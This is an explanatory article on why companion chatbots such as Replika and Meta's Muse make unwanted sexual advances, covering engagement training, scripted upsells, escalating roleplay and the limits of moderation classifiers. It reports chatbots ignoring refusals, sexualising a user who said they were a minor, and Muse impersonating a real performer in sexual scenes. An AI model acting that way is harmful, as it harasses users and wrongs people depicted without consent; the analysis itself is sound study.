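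In week-long tests with real users, the method increased engagement in seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public. The largest increase was 19.4 percent, in a measure of how much active users engaged with the characters.

The paper doesn't examine sexual content, and Meta filters unsafe conversations out of the training data. Still, the ten-minute signal shows how training for engagement could encourage unwanted advances. The signal counts a reply within ten minutes as a success, so if the filter misses the exchange, an advance that the user answers with "stop that" counts the same as a welcome one.

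The twelfth version of Meta's chatbot shows that a high predicted score can be wrong. The scoring model rated its replies above the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time on conversations from real users, well above the usual range, but measured engagement fell by 2.9 percent. Over the course of the project, the share of replies that broke instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 percent, so training for engagement evidently doesn't have to make a chatbot worse at following instructions.

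Developers may find affection an especially tempting signal to train on. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compared reactions to Meta's general-purpose assistant with whether people were still using it in their second week. "Love" reactions were more strongly linked to continued use than thumbs up were, so the researchers trained a model to predict them. Replika users could also label a message "love", according to Vice's *My AI Is Sexually Harassing Me* (2023). On a companion app, affectionate messages would probably get more of these labels than neutral ones, but that is a guess about Replika.

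Kuyda has denied that Replika trains for engagement. She told Fortune (2023) that the company makes its money from subscriptions, so it does not need to maximise the time people spend in the app. She said it instead checks whether they feel happier or less lonely. If that is right, Meta's kind of training explains little about Replika. Fedorenko's account of training on upvotes would still apply, since a company can seek users' approval without trying to keep them online longer.

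Researchers may be able to test such denials from the outside. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) studied how companion chatbots respond to users in distress. It applied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would best explain a behaviour, to chatbot transcripts. The same method could show whether a companion acts as if it were rewarded for making advances, though not whether the company trained it that way on purpose.

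### Personas and messages the app sends first

A chatbot may make an early advance because its persona is written to be flirtatious, as many popular Character.AI characters are. In that case, anyone who reads the character's description can see the cause.

Replika's chatbot has made advances even when its relationship setting wasn't romantic. Vice's reporter tried the free version, which sets the relationship to "friend", and the chatbot flirted aggressively and asked several times for romantic roleplay. One reviewer had chosen the "brother" setting so that Replika wouldn't hit on them, but it did anyway. If the setting told the model to act as a friend or a brother, that instruction didn't override whatever else was causing the advances.

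Some of the sexual content came from outside the language model. Kuyda said in the podcast that Replika had once been 90 percent scripts and stored replies, and that by early 2023 it was 90 percent generated text, so some messages could still have been scripted. The sexual pictures had a separate source. A Reddit user said Replika's "spicy selfies" came from a database of illustrations organised by skin colour and pose. A model may say it misses someone because people talk that way in its training text, but it can send a stock picture of lingerie only if someone has built the picture library and a way to send from it.

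Meta's characters can also send images without being asked. Meta included an example of this in the training data only if annotators agreed that an image suited that point in the conversation. A similar check at Replika might have prevented its chatbot from sending romantic selfies to a user who was upset about her boyfriend.

### Advances that end in a sales offer

Replika had a financial reason to interest people in romance. The basic app was free, but users had to pay to make the chatbot their romantic partner. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) reports that a subscription cost $69.99 a year, including extras such as voice calls, and that 250,000 of Replika's 2 million users subscribed. If all of them had paid that price, subscriptions would have brought in about $17.5 million a year.

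Three of the codes that Namvarpour and colleagues applied to their 800 complaints bear on this:

| What the reviewers described | Complaints | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot sent unwanted photos or asked for the user's own | 106 | 13.2% |
| A romantic or sexual approach led to a subscription offer | 93 | 11.6% |
| Sexual behaviour began early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |

The rows overlap, so the numbers can't be added. The 93 sales complaints are the clearest evidence of a commercial motive. Reviewers described a flirtatious message or a blurred photo, followed by an offer to unlock more by subscribing. In its seventh message, one person's chatbot said it had missed them and invited them to view blurred lingerie pictures. Another reviewer said the chatbot tried to sell them a $110 subscription without first greeting them.

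When a chatbot makes a sexual advance after six messages, it has had hardly anything to learn from that user, so the cause has to lie in its training, its instructions or a script. These early advances help to rule out the explanation, sometimes given by companies and users, that a chatbot flirts because the user has taught it to.

The paywall also interfered with ordinary conversation. Some reviews suggested that Replika used simple keyword detection to identify content for paying customers. One user complained that they couldn't even mention a partly sexual problem without premium. Such an app could make unwanted sexual advances to some users while blocking others who needed to discuss sex.

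Some paying users also got sexual content they hadn't asked for. Vice's reporter bought a subscription and changed the relationship to "girlfriend", and the chatbot began sending sexual images unprompted. A reviewer who had paid $5 for the romantic setting complained that Replika assaulted them in roleplay.

Replika's advertisements also promised sexual content. Vice reported that in 2022 the company began running advertisements on Instagram and TikTok that were open about the app's sexual features. When the company later said it had never intended Replika for erotic roleplay, users pointed to the advertisements as proof that it had, according to PC Gamer and The Decoder. In the summer of 2024, Namvarpour and colleagues found more advertisements promoting flirting, roleplay and provocative selfies. Facebook's advertising library listed Replika as having paid for them.

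Other advertisements appealed to people who wanted help. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) accuses the company of promising emotional and therapeutic benefits to vulnerable people without clinical evidence. Both kinds of advertising would bring people looking for sex and people looking for comfort into the same app. If the company trained one model on everyone's ratings, the ratings from people looking for sex would help shape the chatbot that people looking for comfort talked to.

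The sales model may also have changed what the language model wrote, but this is less certain. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, Namvarpour and colleagues have suggested that charging for sexual roleplay could give the AI an incentive to tease users with it. That could happen if the company trained the model on purchases, or tested several versions and kept the one that sold the most subscriptions. There is no direct evidence that Replika did either. A script that inserts an offer after a flirtatious message would be enough to produce most of the 93 complaints.

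In Kuyda's account, by contrast, users discovered that an unfiltered model would produce sexual content, and the company's first reaction, in about 2018, was to stop it. She says the company relented after hearing from people who were bereaved, disabled or unable to have a relationship, long before it charged for anything. She also says it never built features for erotic use and could have earned far more if it had.

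Her account of how it started is plausible, since the complaints go back to Replika's release in 2017. Sales can't have caused the earliest advances if the company wasn't yet selling anything. But the claim that the company built nothing for erotic use is hard to believe, because the app had a library of lingerie pictures and advertisements for them. Most likely, the model already tended to flirt and the company found a way to make money from it.

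### Replika's models, selfies and complaints

Namvarpour and colleagues plotted the share of each month's reviews that complained of sexual harassment and compared it with changes to the app. Some of the dates come from the company and others from a log of updates that users compiled:

| Date | Change to Replika | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Release, with mostly scripted replies | Present from the start |
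| March to June 2020 | GPT-2 generates replies, then the company gets early access to GPT-3 | Rise as generated text replaces scripts |
| January to August 2021 | The company stops using GPT-3 and moves to its own GPT-2, trained on user feedback | Possibly a further rise |
| September 2022 | Chatbots can send selfies, with erotic ones from female avatars only | Surge |
| December 2022 | Erotic selfies from male avatars | Peak at 2.97% of reviews |
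| Early 2023 | The company restricts erotic roleplay | Marked fall |

The paper's text dates the peak to December 2023, which must be a mistake for December 2022, because the reviews end in October 2023 and the researchers place the peak just before the press coverage of early 2023. Their timeline also shows that the highest share of complaints coincided with the release of erotic selfies for male avatars.

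The model changes are hard to interpret. The researchers link increases in complaints both to the arrival of GPT-3 and to its replacement by a smaller model, so model size can't explain them. They suggest that the company lost some control each time, first when generated text replaced scripts and again when the company moved to a less constrained model of its own. Fedorenko's slides are consistent with this, since they list compliance with OpenAI's terms of use as a drawback of GPT-3. But the researchers found this pattern after looking at the data, and several other explanations would fit so few increases equally well.

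There is stronger evidence that the selfie feature led to complaints. Complaints surged when the feature appeared and fell after the company restricted sexual content. Reports of unwanted photos were especially common in the months before February 2023. More complaints about sexual pictures would be expected once an app started sending them.

Even so, the timing doesn't prove that selfies caused the peak. The company was also running sexual advertisements in those months, which could have changed who signed up and what they expected. The measure is a share of reviews, so it can rise without any increase in complaints if fewer people write about other things. Press coverage came after the peak, so it can't have caused it, but it may have encouraged people to complain in January 2023, when Vice noticed many one-star reviews about sexual aggression.

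The December release is also in some doubt. For an article published that January, a Vice reporter tried the app for about a month and couldn't get a sexual selfie from a male Replika. Other users had noticed the same problem. Either the feature had reached only some people or the date in the users' log is wrong, and both possibilities make the release a weaker explanation for the peak.

The fall in complaints doesn't identify the cause either. By restricting sexual content in general, the company limited the model's flirting at about the same time as it limited much of what it had been selling. Complaints would have fallen whichever of the two had caused them.

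The company may have the data to answer this question. It already tests new versions on some users and compares how often they flag messages as offensive. If it introduced selfies gradually, it could compare users who had the feature with users who didn't during the same weeks, when both groups were seeing the same advertisements and news.

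## How roleplay started by the user leads to unwanted or harmful content

Chatbots sometimes send upsetting sexual messages during roleplay the users started. The user may have wanted an adventure, a romance or an explicit scene, and the chatbot added something they hadn't agreed to. In other cases the user got what they wanted, but the roleplay harmed someone outside the conversation.

### How much sexual roleplay people ask for

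Sexual roleplay seems to be a small part of what people do with general-purpose chatbots, though estimates vary widely. OpenAI's analysis of ChatGPT use put games and roleplay of every kind at 0.4 percent of messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. That is still about 10 million of the 2.5 billion messages sent each day, though sexual roleplay can only be part of them.

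OpenAI's sample excluded deleted conversations, banned accounts and people who had opted out of having their messages used for training. People who use ChatGPT for sexual conversations are probably more likely than most to be excluded for one of these reasons, so the real share may be higher.

Other estimates come from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT through a free website. Two Washington Post reporters sorted a random sample of 458 conversations and found that 21 percent were creative writing or roleplay (Willison, 2024), a category that also includes poems and bedtime stories. The margin of error is about four percentage points. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) used more than 500,000 of the English conversations and found that over a third involved fiction, including fan fiction and erotica.

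A few very active people can push up figures like these, which count conversations rather than people. The games site Automaton singled out one WildChat user who spent months generating fan fiction about pregnancy in a single video game. It also reported that requests for sexual content were common in the study. A free chatbot site probably also attracts some users who can't get what they want elsewhere.

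One study estimated sexual roleplay separately from other fiction, using 100,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing language models, and Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. Sumability's *Study Finds 10% of Real-World Chatbot Conversations Focus on Erotic Topics* reports that 3.91 percent were sexual roleplay and 5.71 percent were requests for explicit stories.

That is almost ten times OpenAI's figure for roleplay of all kinds. The gap is more likely due to differences in the two services' users and rules than to how roleplay was counted. OpenAI counted messages and the other researchers counted conversations, but roleplay tends to run long, so counting messages should make it look more common.

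Companion chatbots have much higher rates. Romantic or intimate roleplay appeared in 68.0 percent of the sessions that users donated to *The Rise of AI Companions*, and most of the popular Character.AI characters have an intimate premise. People choose these apps because they want a relationship or a story, and the character's greeting often begins one before the user types anything. Many of those scenes never go beyond romance, so the share with explicit content must be lower. Public posts can't provide that figure, since *Me and My Bot* suggests that sexual use could be common even though people prefer not to discuss it with strangers.

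### How a scene escalates

On Replika, users often start a roleplay by typing an action for their character between asterisks, such as sitting down by a fire. The chatbot responds with an action of its own. Zhang and colleagues write that this feature was meant to make conversations more immersive, but that it also made it easy to introduce sexual and violent behaviour.

The model replies by continuing the conversation, so if each action has brought the two characters closer, the next one probably will too. The kind of story matters too. Kieserman and colleagues found that intimate roleplay on Character.AI shares many storylines with romantic fiction, and that a substantial number of the intimate characters involved violence or a power imbalance. In stories like that, a character who hesitates often soon gives in. A model that has learned from them may treat hesitation as a cue to continue,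 although neither study tested this.

Small increases in intimacy also add up. If each reply from a chatbot has a one-in-ten chance of making the scene more intimate, the chance that this happens at least once in 20 replies is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. A user who answers with a smile or a change of subject doesn't move the scene back, so the next increase starts from the new level.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Generative AI Is Intimate, Sexy, and Violent*, studied sexual and violent chatbots that users had shared on the site FlowGPT, and found that some produced explicit material even when the prompts weren't erotic. The people using these chatbots had at least opened one made for adult content, which people on a general companion app may not have done.

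A persona is another reason a chatbot may continue the roleplay. A chatbot instructed to play a teasing, devoted husband has to break character to ask whether the user is comfortable. It may also interpret the user's "no" as a line from the user's character and respond with more teasing.

The invented scene below shows how these causes can work together. An adult user plays a traveller, and the chatbot's persona is a charming innkeeper.

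| Step | What happens | Who introduced the change | What the user has agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user writes that the traveller comes in from the snow and sits by the fire | User: the scene itself | An adventure story |
| 2 | The chatbot writes that the innkeeper brings soup and admires the traveller's eyes | Chatbot: flirting | An adventure story |
| 3 | The user writes that the traveller laughs and takes the innkeeper's hand | User: touch | Flirting and holding hands |
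| 4 | The chatbot writes that the innkeeper kisses the traveller | Chatbot: kissing | Flirting and holding hands |
| 5 | The user writes that the traveller kisses back | Nobody | Kissing |
| 6 | The chatbot writes that the innkeeper leads the traveller upstairs and begins to undress them | Chatbot: sexual contact | Kissing |
| 7 | The user writes that the traveller steps back and says no | User: refusal | Nothing further, unless the user says otherwise |
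| 8 | The chatbot writes that the innkeeper doesn't believe the traveller and carries on | Chatbot: ignoring the refusal | Nothing further |

The user started the scene and touched the other character first, but the chatbot introduced the flirting, the kiss and the sexual contact. The user never agreed to the sexual contact, so the chatbot had already gone too far at step 6. Consent to the scene ended at step 7, and by step 8 the chatbot was continuing despite a refusal.

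Step 4 is harder to judge because the chatbot had the innkeeper kiss the traveller without asking, but the user turned out to like it. Under a strict rule of affirmative consent, the chatbot should have waited. It could have done so within the story by writing that the innkeeper leans closer and letting the user decide what the traveller does. Similarly, at step 6 it could have written that the innkeeper glances at the stairs, so that the user could change the subject without having to refuse anything.

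The refusal at step 7 is also ambiguous, because another user might type the same words wanting the traveller to resist and the innkeeper to persist. The chatbot can't know which user it has, but wrongly continuing is worse than wrongly stopping. A user who wanted to continue can restart the spoiled scene with a sentence, whereas continuing when the user wanted to stop is what so many Replika reviewers complained about. An out-of-character message would normally clear up the doubt, provided the chatbot acts on it.

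Some chatbots have ignored even clear statements from users. Namvarpour and colleagues coded 85 complaints (10.6 percent) as failures of safety measures such as downvotes, relationship settings and stop phrases. One reviewer said Replika kept sexualising them in roleplay after they told it they were a minor. A user's age is a fact about the user, so there was no good reason to treat it as part of the story.

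### Whether roleplay is a main source of harassment

The two studies of Replika seem to disagree about roleplay. Zhang and colleagues write that sexual misconduct "often arises from roleplay", but Namvarpour and colleagues coded only 23 of 800 complaints (2.9 percent) as inappropriate roleplay.

Zhang and colleagues could identify roleplay directly because their screenshots showed the asterisks and who had typed them, but they don't report how many of the 1,678 instances of sexual misconduct involved it. They do report that most of the physical aggression took place in roleplay, as expected, since a chatbot can hit someone only in an imagined scene.

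Some sexual advances also take the form of roleplay that the user never started. For example, a user may be talking about work when Replika writes that it grabs and kisses them. "Arises from roleplay" could therefore describe how Replika made its advances rather than what led to them.

The screenshots probably also contain more roleplay than ordinary conversations do, because dramatic scenes are more fun to share. Some users create these scenes deliberately, as in a popular challenge on the Replika forum where people handed the chatbot an imaginary gun or knife to see what it would do.

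The reviews have the opposite weakness, because roleplay could easily be present in complaints that the researchers filed under something else. They could count a complaint as roleplay only if the reviewer mentioned it, and they had removed every review longer than 68 tokens, or roughly 50 words. Someone who typed a hug in asterisks and got a sexual reply might write only that the app had turned creepy. The paper quotes one reviewer's complaint that Replika "assaults using asterisk roleplay" as an example of failed safety measures, though that complaint may also be one of the 23.

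The 23 complaints are therefore a minimum. They make up 4.8 percent of the 483 complaints that had enough detail to classify. If all 317 vague complaints also involved roleplay, the total would be 340, or 42.5 percent of all 800, and some complaints given other codes could have involved it too. Based on these reviews, roleplay could be a minor or a major source of harassment.

User-started roleplay can't fully explain Replika's advances, because the chatbot sometimes made them within the first few messages, before the user had time to build a romantic scene. On this evidence, it is reasonable to think that many of the advances took the form of roleplay, but there is no good basis for saying that users started most of them.

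Researchers could narrow this down by counting the cases of sexual misconduct in Zhang and colleagues' data that include an action in asterisks and checking who wrote the first one. The answer would still be uncertain, because many screenshots begin partway through a scene. A screenshot of steps 3 and 4 at the inn would suggest that the user started it, while a screenshot of steps 6 to 8 would show only a chatbot ignoring a refusal. Complete donated conversations would avoid this problem.

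### When the user is willing and someone else is harmed

A recent test of Muse, an AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026, showed that the user's consent doesn't cover a real person whom the chatbot imitates. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes it as a chat-based assistant that is more proactive than a typical chatbot and can be named and customised by users.

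*No One Is Like This* (Cole, 2026) reports on a test by Vanniall, an adult performer whose fans had told her they "practised" talking to her with chatbots. She posed as a fan hoping to meet Vanniall at a convention and asked Muse to play Vanniall. Muse had just summarised what it could find about her, including her complaints about AI deepfakes of herself that she often couldn't get taken down. The conversation therefore already contained evidence that she objected to sexual imitations.

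At first, Muse agreed to a friendly meeting but refused to play Vanniall as someone who never says no. It also refused to infer her consent from her job, replying that "her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay". But it then played a "fictional" performer who, according to Cole, was indistinguishable from Vanniall. That character said yes to everything and escalated each advance.

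One of the scenes was set at a convention, where a drunken fan had recently grabbed the real Vanniall and tried to pull her towards the toilets. She wanted to see whether Muse would stop such a scene or say anything to a person who behaved that way, and found that it encouraged him. Cole then repeated the test and writes in *Way more terrifying than I expected* (2026) that she also found the results disturbing.

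These tests show that Muse could produce such a scene with what Cole calls "light prompting", but they don't show how many fans have done it. They also show why checking the user's consent isn't enough. The supposed fan never refused anything, so a system looking for an unwilling user would have found nothing wrong. Muse had identified the missing consent as Vanniall's, but then acted as if calling her fictional solved the problem, although the character still looked and sounded like her.

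In October, before Cole's report, Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts defended sexual conversations with Muse, telling the magazine WIRED that adults could choose them and that the company didn't block what he described as lawful adult behaviour (林, 2026, *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣*, "Muse's adult conversations stir controversy, and Meta separates private chat from social promotion"). Meta was also facing complaints from adult performers, whose Instagram accounts it had repeatedly restricted (Loupia, 2026, *Meta autorise son IA à envoyer des sextos*, "Meta allows its AI to send sexts"). Another spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, replied that an adult's private conversation with an AI was different from promoting a service on social media.

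Those replies make sense for an adult talking to an invented character. They don't answer Vanniall's objection, because she wasn't the one who chose the conversation. Muse's terms require users to be 18 or over. They also prohibit intimate images made without consent and violations of other people's privacy. The rule on images wouldn't cover a scene told only in words, and it is less clear whether the privacy rule would.

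It is debatable whether a private written scene harms the person it depicts. The scene with Vanniall differs from an unspoken sexual fantasy about a celebrity, which few would say wrongs anyone. A fan who only imagines Vanniall has to make up her side of the conversation, but Muse wrote it for him using facts it had looked up about her, and it could do the same for any number of other fans. The scene was also supposed to be practice for meeting her. If a fan arrives at a convention having rehearsed with a version of her that never objects, she has to deal with him. There is no evidence yet on whether such practice changes how fans behave, but Vanniall's objection to being imitated doesn't depend on it.

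Other scenes depict children. A letter from the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) cites press reports that some of Meta's earlier AI personas identified as children and engaged in sexual roleplay with adult users. Those adults may have been willing, as Vanniall's supposed fan was.

### Who is responsible for a scene the user started

Some people hold adult users responsible for whatever follows from a scene they chose to start, arguing that they could steer it and could close the app at any time. One Replika reviewer blamed other users for the chatbot's behaviour, writing that if it learned from conversations, people had turned it into "a big pervert".

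Wall Street Journal testers posing as 13- to 17-year-olds had conversations with Meta's chatbots that turned sexual. In 2025, a Meta spokesperson called the testing "so manufactured it's hypothetical" and said sexual content made up 0.02 percent of AI responses to under-18s over 30 days, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*.

Meta had a point about the tests, because a bad reply that someone worked hard to get is poor evidence of how often ordinary users receive one. But 0.02 percent is one response in 5,000, and we can't tell from a share of responses how many teenagers received them. The argument is even weaker in Vanniall's case. Her test was artificial, but she ran it because real fans had told her they were doing something similar.

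However, the user controls only half of the conversation. In the scene at the inn, the user wrote about holding hands and the chatbot wrote about undressing. The company chose the model's training, its filters and how firmly it stays in character. Meta's Muse declined part of the request early on, which makes it hard to argue that a chatbot merely reflects what the user wants.

Companies can also influence how a scene starts. Character.AI's profile pages offer AI-generated opening lines, so a user can start a roleplay by clicking on words they didn't write. Users created many of the companions on Meta's platforms. But the press reports in the South Carolina letter say that Meta had approved these companions and recommended them as "popular", and that the vast majority engaged in sexual scenarios with adults.

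Whom people blame for a chatbot's behavior varies with the setting, though this doesn't settle who deserves the blame. Kieserman and colleagues cite research in which customers blamed the company for a customer-service chatbot's mistakes, while Replika users who had trouble in their relationships tended to blame the developers. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting offensive messages in public, people shifted some of the blame to the chatbot itself or to the users who had provoked it.

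It is fairer to divide responsibility by what each side contributed. A user who knowingly asks for a sexual scene is responsible for the request and has no grounds to complain that the company provided it. The company is responsible for sexual content that the model adds without the user's agreement and for anything the model continues after the user refuses. If the scene imitates a real person who hasn't agreed to it, both are at fault, because the user requested the imitation and the company supplied it.

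A company can't meet its share of this responsibility by stopping the chatbot from adding anything new. In NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*, Kieserman says that people who create characters want to explore fantasies with a technology that can give "unexpected feedback". A partner who only repeated the user's ideas would be dull. But a chatbot can surprise a user in many ways. If the innkeeper had turned out to be a spy, for example, the user would have had no reason to say no at step 7.

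## How automatic filters judge whether sexual content is wanted

In the scene at the inn, the user enjoyed the kiss but refused what followed. A filter that blocked all sexual content would have blocked the kiss too, and allowing all of it would have let the innkeeper continue after the refusal. To help this user, a filter would have to estimate whether they wanted each new step. Most current filters only check whether a message is sexual, which is much easier.

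### From a message to an action

OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model that classifies text and images. A developer's software sends the model a message, and the model returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, including sexual content, harassment and violence. OpenAI describes each score as the model's confidence that the content belongs in that category. The software can then flag messages that score above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7 for sexual content, a companion app would flag a reply that scores 0.83 and send one that scores 0.4.

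Llama Guard is a family of language models from Meta used for moderation. Each model takes a list of forbidden categories followed by the conversation, and outputs "safe", or "unsafe" with the categories that apply. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains that developers can turn this into a score by taking the probability that the model's answer begins with "unsafe".

A score has no effect until the company decides how to use it. OpenAI advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policies, which might mean hiding a reply or sending it to a human reviewer. It also warns that developers may have to adjust their thresholds when OpenAI updates the scoring model. If an app displays a reply while the chatbot is still writing it, the scores arrive only once the reply is complete, and by then the user may have read an unwanted advance.

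### What the categories cover

OpenAI's "sexual" category covers content meant to arouse sexual excitement, except sex education and wellness. Its "harassment" category covers harassing language towards any target. A tenderly worded advance would probably count as sexual but not as harassment, even if the user had just said no.

Llama Guard 4's category for sex crimes mentions sexual harassment, but it is defined as content that enables, encourages or excuses such crimes, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. That definition fits a message defending groping better than a message in which a chatbot gropes the user's character.

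AILuminate, a safety test from the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, has similar categories. It treats sexual content as a hazard that depends on the product, so testers can leave it out for an adult service. However, it tests only one prompt and one reply at a time. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* says the test excludes hazards that need a longer context, so it does not check whether a chatbot persists after a user refuses.

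Some newer classifiers come closer. The sexual category in *GLiGuard* (2026) includes non-consensual scenarios, though an adult may want to act out such a scene. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*, built a classifier called CompanionGuard for companion chatbots, using Zhang and colleagues' list of harms. Of the systems compared here, it is the only one whose built-in categories name unwanted advances by the chatbot:

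| System | Relevant categories | Treatment of unwanted advances |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | Sexual; sexual content involving minors; harassment | No separate category |
| Llama Guard 4 | Sex crimes; child exploitation; sexual content | Harassment appears as an example of a sex crime |
| AILuminate | Sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; sexual content | Harassment appears as an example of a sex-related crime |
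| GLiGuard | Sexual content; child safety | Non-consensual scenarios fall under sexual content |
| CompanionGuard | Sexual misconduct | Named, but combined with minors, explicit material and unethical sex |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Whatever the developer writes | Possible, if the developer writes such a policy |

Even CompanionGuard has no category for unwanted advances alone. Its label for sexual misconduct also covers sexually explicit material, so it could apply whether an adult user had agreed to the scene or refused it.

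The last system in the table has no fixed categories. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that takes a written policy along with the content and returns a verdict with an explanation. A company could write a policy against sexual content that continues after a refusal. OpenAI has published policies for teenage users, including one on romantic or violent roleplay. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) describes these policies as a starting point. Companies can also rewrite Llama Guard's category descriptions, so they can make up for the lack of a standard category more easily than they can get evidence about what the user wanted.

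### Why a single message isn't enough

People can usually agree on whether a text is sexual. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, three researchers independently labelled 300 chatbot conversations, and their agreement score for sexually explicit material was 0.95. Software is good at this task too. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports that in tests from September 2024 its model scored 0.950 for sexual content, the highest of the 13 categories, and 0.832 for harassment. The model's score is the average share of flags that are correct as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, and a perfect classifier would score 1.

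A classifier that processes only the chatbot's message can't reliably tell whether the user wanted it. In the two invented exchanges at the start, the chatbot's last message is identical, but one user wanted it and the other didn't. The classifier has to give the message the same score both times, so it gets one case wrong at any threshold. A more powerful model would have the same problem, because the difference isn't in the text it receives.

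Giving a classifier the earlier messages helps only if it uses them to judge whether the sexual content was wanted. Llama Guard's input can include earlier messages, but its instructions limit the verdict to the last one. OpenAI's tool scores the model's input and its reply separately. If a user wrote "stop" and the chatbot replied with a kiss, the "stop" would probably score low in every category and the kiss might score high for sexual content, but neither score would show that the kiss came after a refusal.

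A classifier that judges whether content is wanted would need several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier requests | The user asked for this kind of scene | The request may have been for a kiss only, or the user may have changed their mind |
| Refusals | The user objected | The user's character may be refusing as part of the story |
| Out-of-character messages | What the user wants, in their own words | Many users don't know the convention and never write one |
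| Chosen relationship | Whether the user came for friendship or romance | Choosing a romantic partner is not agreement to explicit content |
| Age status | Whether the user's agreement can count at all | A user may have given a false age |

Limits the user has saved in the app's settings would also be useful evidence, as would the user's corrections to the chatbot. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) found that 10.5 percent of the posts studied expressed a wish to manage boundaries with chatbots, about both conversation content and personal information. When a character crossed a content boundary, these Character.AI users expected to be able to steer it back.

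Silence is weak evidence either way. A user who ignores an advance and talks about dinner may be uncomfortable or may just be hungry.

### Estimating whether the user wants it

The classifier's target should be the probability that the content is unwanted, given the message and everything in the table. It can be written as:

P(unwanted | message, earlier requests, refusals, out-of-character messages, chosen relationship, age status)

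The vertical bar means "given". As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 2 percent of all sexual messages are unwanted, or one for every 49 wanted ones. Suppose also that a typed "no" is 30 times as common just before an unwanted message as just before a wanted one. After a "no", the odds that the message is unwanted become 30 to 49, so the probability rises from 2 to 38 percent.

An out-of-character refusal is much clearer evidence. If it is 500 times as common before an unwanted message as before a wanted one, the odds that the message is unwanted become 500 to 49, a probability of 91 percent. A specific request from the user lowers the estimate. If such requests are one-twentieth as common before unwanted messages, the probability falls from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent.

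In practice, a company couldn't multiply these numbers together for each new clue. Someone who chose the "friend" setting is also more likely to type "no", so treating the two as independent would count some information twice. A model trained on complete conversations could learn how the clues combine, but it would need examples in which users had said whether they welcomed the content.

Age has to be handled differently because a child's enthusiasm doesn't make sexual content acceptable. If the user is known to be a minor, the filter should treat sexual content as unwanted whatever the conversation contains. If the user's age is uncertain, the filter can combine the risk that the user is a minor with the risk that an adult wouldn't want the message. If those risks are 10 percent and 2 percent, the combined risk is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.02), or 11.8 percent.

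### Why most flags can be wrong

A classifier can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms when the thing it is looking for is rare. Suppose a service sends 1,000,000 sexual messages, of which 2 percent are unwanted, and its classifier is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds:

| | Unwanted | Wanted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19,000 | 49,000 | 68,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 931,000 | 932,000 |
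| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier catches 19,000 of the 20,000 unwanted messages. But it flags 5 percent of the 980,000 wanted ones, so only 19,000 of its 68,000 flags, or 28 percent, are correct. If the service blocked every flagged message, it would block more than two wanted messages for each unwanted one.

The same classifier's flags would be correct much more often on messages that follow a refusal. Suppose 10,000 sexual messages come soon after a user has typed "no", and 40 percent of them are unwanted. The classifier would catch 3,800 of the 4,000 unwanted messages and flag 300 of the 6,000 wanted ones, so 93 percent of its flags would be correct. A company with a limited budget should therefore check these messages first, though it would miss every advance that the user hadn't yet refused.

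### Where to set the threshold

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let p be the probability that a message is unwanted, C_fp the harm from a false alarm (a "false positive") and C_fn the harm from a miss (a "false negative").

If the system intervenes, it makes a mistake only when the message was wanted, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. If it does nothing, it makes a mistake only when the message was unwanted, and the expected cost is p × C_fn. Intervening is better when:

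p × C_fn > (1 − p) × C_fp

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If sending an unwanted message is as bad as interrupting a wanted one, the system should intervene when the probability that the message is unwanted exceeds 0.5. If sending an unwanted message is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. The system should then intervene even when there is an 85 percent chance that the user would have welcomed the message, because the remaining 15 percent chance that it is unwanted exceeds the threshold.

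Whether the classifier is worth using depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 9, acting on all 68,000 flags results in 49,000 units from interruptions and 9,000 from misses, a total of 58,000. Doing nothing results in 180,000, so the classifier is well worth using even though 72 percent of its flags are wrong. If the two errors are equally harmful, acting on the flags results in 50,000 units and doing nothing results in 20,000, so the classifier does more harm than good.

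No formula can determine how bad each kind of error is. Someone who has told an app to stop four times would consider a missed unwanted message much worse than would someone whose love scene has just disappeared for the third time that evening. The calculation also requires the probability that the message is unwanted. A score of 0.8 for sexual content means only that the message is very likely sexual, so a company can't use it as that probability.

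### How classifiers perform on companion conversations

*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 language models on 2,123 real Replika conversations from Reddit. The models had to place each conversation in one of eight harmful categories or mark it as harmless. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at about 86 percent. Nearly all the models were reliable when they labelled a conversation as sexual, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 98 percent of the time.

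The category includes conversations that users enjoyed. The correct label is the same for a happy couple's roleplay and an advance made after a refusal, so a model could score perfectly without distinguishing them.

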